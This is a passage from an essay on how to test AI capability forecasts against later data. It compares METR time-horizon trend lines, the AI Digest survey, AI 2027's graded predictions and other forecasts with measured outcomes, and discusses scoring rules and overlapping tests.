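Raising the ceiling by five percentage points brings the middle date forward by two years, and lowering it by five removes the date. We can't tell from past data which ceiling is right, because the curves are almost the same while automation is around 40%. The rows for software growth probably exaggerate the uncertainty, since someone who believed in 50-fold growth would also conclude that each unit of effective compute had automated less work, and would raise 1/v.

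The developers make a rough version of this last check by hand. Lifland and Brendan Halstead both thought the model's range was too narrow, so they adjusted its forecasts. The model gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by 2062, and in December Lifland moved that date to 2085, mostly to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. In the Q2.5 update, Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%.

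Agreement between methods needs the same scrutiny as a narrow range. Kokotajlo got similar dates for the automated coder from the horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and became slightly more confident as a result. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the methods share the rest of the model. The developers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo and Lifland also still disagree about when AI will match top experts, and when a reader pointed out that their forecasts had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Two people using the same equations and public data can reach forecasts years apart solely because they choose different parameter values.

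For Kwa's model, at least, measuring f twice, a year apart, would narrow the range. The log-odds of automation rise by v × 2.56 a year, so the two measurements would give that rate directly, without separate estimates of v and of growth in effective compute. Starting from 40% in January 2026, the model without feedback predicts the following for January 2027.

| 1/v | Automation | Implied uplift, 1 / (1 − f) |
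|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 61% | 2.6 |
| 4.2 | 55% | 2.2 |

Reliable measurements of uplift at two dates would easily separate the first row from the others, but existing estimates aren't good enough. The calculations based on merged code put researchers' uplift in mid-2026 between 1.3 and 4.3, a range that includes the predictions of all three rows. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys of Anthropic staff at two dates seven months apart, between which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. Converted to automation, that is a rise from 20% to 75%, which implies a 1/v of about 0.6, far below the lowest value Kwa considered. But the first survey selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, the figures cover coding rather than all research, and developers have misjudged their own speedup before. Until someone measures uplift consistently at two dates, the width of Kwa's range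 will depend on which guess about 1/v the forecaster accepts.

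## Testing forecasts against later data

The most reliable way to check a forecast is to compare it with what later happens. The comparison is fair only if the forecaster decides how to compare them before seeing the result.

### Setting up the test

The forecaster first publishes the model, its data and the date. Without a written record, people can easily remember only the forecasts that came true. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months, and the four-month figure came from a separate fit to the most recent models.

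The forecaster also fixes the measure and a rule for which new models count. The rule should cover whether unreleased models qualify, whether to date a model by its release or its evaluation, and what happens if the measure changes. For example, a survey on AI progress in 2025, run by the website AI Digest, asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. The survey's median forecast for the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the survey, first recorded a best score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

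The next step is to compare the forecast with a simple baseline. The simplest is "no change", but almost anything beats it when a quantity grows quickly. A harder baseline to beat assumes that last year's growth continues. If a complicated model can't beat that, its extra parameters haven't improved the forecast that far ahead.

Finally, the forecaster scores both the central estimate and the range. For a time horizon, the error is easiest to read in doublings:

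error = log₂(outcome / forecast)

Over many forecasts, 80% ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. This check alone would reward ranges too wide to be useful, so statisticians also use the interval score:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Here α is the probability the forecaster left outside the range, which is 0.05 for a 95% range. Lower scores are better. A wide range raises the score a little every time, and a narrow range that misses the outcome raises it a lot.

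Checking whether a forecaster's 80% ranges are accurate takes many forecasts. If the ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time, there is still about a one in six chance that at least eight of ten outcomes will fall within them.

### Many forecasts, few tests

Forecasts of a single trend overlap, so they provide fewer tests than their number suggests. Suppose shocks to the time horizon are permanent, as in the random walk, and two forecasts each look t months ahead from starting points d months apart. They share t − d months of shocks, and their errors have a correlation of

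1 − d/t

Two 20-month forecasts made a month apart share 95% of the period they cover, so twelve monthly forecasts provide little more than one independent test. METR's record since 2019 is long enough for only four non-overlapping 20-month periods.

Surveying more people doesn't add independent outcomes to test forecasts against. AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, but each benchmark produced only one outcome, and scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

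Revising a measure can change whether a forecast appears accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 were released 164 days apart in 2025, and METR later measured both on its revised tasks. The table uses each doubling time to project from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5, forecast with a seven-month doubling time | 96 minutes | 102 minutes |
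| GPT-5, forecast with a four-month doubling time | 143 minutes | 153 minutes |
| GPT-5, measured | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

The four-month forecast was almost exact on the original tasks but nearly 30% too low on the revised tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revision also lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, so it steepened the trend as well as shifting it.

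The best protection is to measure several models with both the old and new methods and publish both scores. METR did this when it changed its evaluation software. It ran five models on both versions and found that two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old one.

### METR's 2025 trend lines after 20 months

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) twenty months later, in November 2026. Doubling every four months would bring it to 32 hours (2^5). Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours that month, on a changed set of tasks.

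| Date | Seven-month line | Four-month line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3 hours | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 (best public model) | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | up to 27 hours |

The seven-month line was too low at every date, and by November it was 1.9 doublings short. Measurement error at the start can't explain this, because even a line starting at 106 minutes, the top of METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reaches only 13 hours by November. The miss shows that progress was faster after 2024, not that seven months was a poor description of 2019 to 2024.

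The four-month line missed by only a quarter of a doubling, but METR had fitted it to about six models, and its accuracy depends partly on the date of the test. It was too low at all three earlier dates, by nearly half in February, and slightly too high in November. The result is also uncertain because the tasks changed. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that rate applied to the whole 20 months, the new tasks would have given the best model of March 2025 a horizon of about 35 minutes instead of an hour. The four-month line would then reach 18 hours, and the seven-month line 4 hours. The seven-month line is much too slow from either starting horizon, while the four-month line could be slightly too fast or somewhat too slow.

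With permanent shocks of 0.87 doublings a year, the size estimated earlier from six measurements, the standard deviation after 20 months is about 1.1 doublings, so an outcome of 27 hours is about four times as likely on the four-month line as on the seven-month one. A forecaster who had given the two lines equal odds should now give the four-month line about 80%. The seven-month rate could still describe the long run if 2025 and 2026 were years of unusually fast progress.

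The 95% bootstrap interval for METR's long-run doubling time, 166 to 240 days, implies a horizon of 6 to 13 hours, which is much too low. METR also judged in its announcement that the trend was roughly one to four doublings a year, which implies 3 to 102 hours and easily contains the outcome. If we treat both as 95% ranges, the wide one did better, with an interval score of 5 compared with 45 for the narrow one, though a 32-fold range would be little use for planning.

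### A forecast made just before reasoning models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the capability trend from early autumn 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and its forecast was too low. The paper calls the shortfall slight, but it could have been large, judging by the paper's own numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in June 2024 with a capability of 1.81, and the frontier had risen by about 0.35 units a year up to that spring. Extending that rate for 14 months gives 2.22 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. This forecast would have missed about half the gain, and under the paper's conversion formula, the predicted time horizon would have been nearly five times too short. The paper's fitted line also used models from mid-2024, so it probably rose faster than 0.35 units a year and missed by less.

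A forecaster who sees a miss like this has to decide whether the trend has changed. The paper tested an alarm that fits a line with one bend and reports a speedup if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a true doubling of speed within two to three months. But it also reported a speedup in 38% of simulations where the trend had not changed, so a reported speedup is a reason to look for other evidence. On the real data, it estimated the April 2024 change at 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold.

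### Forecasters and a trend line on the 2025 benchmarks

AI Digest's respondents forecast what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Most expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040, and half expected this by 2030. The starting scores below include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
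|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Across the four percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. The largest miss was on Cybench. After reading respondents' few dozen explanations, Epoch AI suspects this happened because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid publicising high scores on a hacking test.

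Scores on SWE-bench Verified can be compared directly with a simple model's forecast. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which compared six forecasting methods on 38 older language models. They then made their forecast using two curves, one relating release date to a model's Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer) and the other relating Elo rating to benchmark score. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% at the beginning of 2026.

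The trend model's forecast of 87% and the survey's forecast of 88% were both too high. The detailed scenario *AI 2027* did worse. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

The forecast by Pimpale and colleagues turned out too optimistic, although they had warned that it might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer when they answer. The reason may be that the benchmark was running out of solvable problems. Across Epoch AI's own runs of many models, 87% of the problems were solved at least once, so a forecast of 87% or 88% required a single agent to solve about as many as all those models combined. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% for general-purpose agents with little tuning, which is harder to score because it depends on how much tuning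 counts as "little".

The survey's respondents were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

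They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), is 0.26 for these forecasts, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three ratings by one company are too few to judge forecasting skill, but they provide no evidence that success in forecasting benchmarks carries over to risk ratings.

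Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results did not show whose long-term view was right.

### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity in the scenario a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65, with each category of prediction weighted equally. The mean and median across the 15 individual predictions are higher, at 0.75 and 0.84, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule.

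The score for the time horizon forecast depends on which version is tested. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the graph that the developers originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model they had meant to show. A strict test uses the published graph, although the second figure is more informative about the model itself.

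The scenario was more accurate on revenue than the survey. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario came out months after the survey opened, which probably helped. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders says the grade for research uplift was low mainly because the developers had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The grader adds that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

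The developers used the overall pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 0.65 of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifts this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The adjustment assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the speed of events, and the results from 2026 cast doubt on that.

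In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR estimated a twofold speedup for Anthropic in November, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. However, METR's figure covers progress from every source, not just software research, and METR attributes only about 80% of the speedup to AI, which leaves a factor of about 1.8. If software normally accounts for half of progress, software research would have to go 2.6 times as fast to produce that factor. On this measure, the scenario may indeed have been too slow, at least for one company.

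The central run that matched events in 2025 predicted much too fast a rise in the time horizon. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's highest estimate in November was 27 hours at 50% success, a lower bar that gives longer horizons, so the run is too high by a factor of at least four. It matched the data after one year because a curve with ever-faster doublings looks much like an exponential at first.

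Together, these results count against the model's link between the time horizon and research. Anthropic seems to have got roughly the predicted speedup from AI with a far shorter horizon than the model required. The model's developers had expected slower progress than the scenario, so the result counts against the scenario's model run more than against their median dates.

### One question, several kinds of forecast

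Several people have forecast the time horizon for late 2026, which allows a rough comparison between methods.

| Forecast | Made in | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend | March 2025 | 7 hours |
| METR's recent trend | March 2025 | 32 hours |
| *AI 2027*, central run | April 2025 | 120 hours (at 80% success) |
| Rosetta Stone trend | Late 2025 | 27–39 hours |
| Ajeya Cotra, original | January 2026 | 24 hours |
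| Ajeya Cotra, revised | Early 2026 | Over 100 hours |
| METR's measurement | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The Rosetta Stone row adapts a forecast for October 2028 to November 2026, using the paper's slope and conversion formula. The result depends on whether the line starts from GPT-5's score or from the fitted trend.

Cotra explains the two forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In January, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might be faster, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, and Cotra concluded that the January forecast was far too low.

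So far the original forecast looks better. It is within a fifth of a doubling of METR's figure, while the 100 hours in the revised forecast is 1.9 doublings too high. The remaining month would add only about 20% at the current rate. The changed tasks make this comparison less conclusive, since Cotra's revised forecast was for the kinds of software task in METR's older suite, and Cotra anticipated that METR might struggle to make longer ones.

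In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. They gave reasons to expect a sharp departure from the trend, with an eight-hour horizon by August, mainly because of a large increase in reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used, close to the four-month line. METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6.

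In these cases, a small adjustment to the trend did well and larger ones overshot. Not all the simple trends did well, and a forecaster had to choose between their forecasts of 7 and 32 hours. The rows of the table are all compared with the same outcome, so together they are a single test of several methods.

### How far ahead the record extends

Most scored forecasts of AI look no more than a year ahead. Epoch AI judged its eight curves mainly on errors up to six months ahead, and the S-curve with a ceiling of about four hours failed almost as soon as it appeared. The longest regular series comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months. It has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is a poor measure of skill by itself, because a forecaster can raise it by making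 safer predictions.

For forecasts tested after two years, there is only fragmentary evidence. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" is a provisional judgement, so only one prediction has a clear result. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

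The record for the time horizon stops at 20 months because METR introduced the measure in March 2025. A forecaster can run tests on METR's estimates for models going back to 2019, but will already know that those horizons grew steadily.

METR said in 2025 that if the long-run trend continued for two to four more years, AI would be able to do many week-long tasks. That forecast can be tested between March 2027 and March 2029, and the Rosetta Stone forecast can be tested in October 2028. Evidence about forecasts over longer periods comes from other technologies, where Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of costs extend to 20 years.
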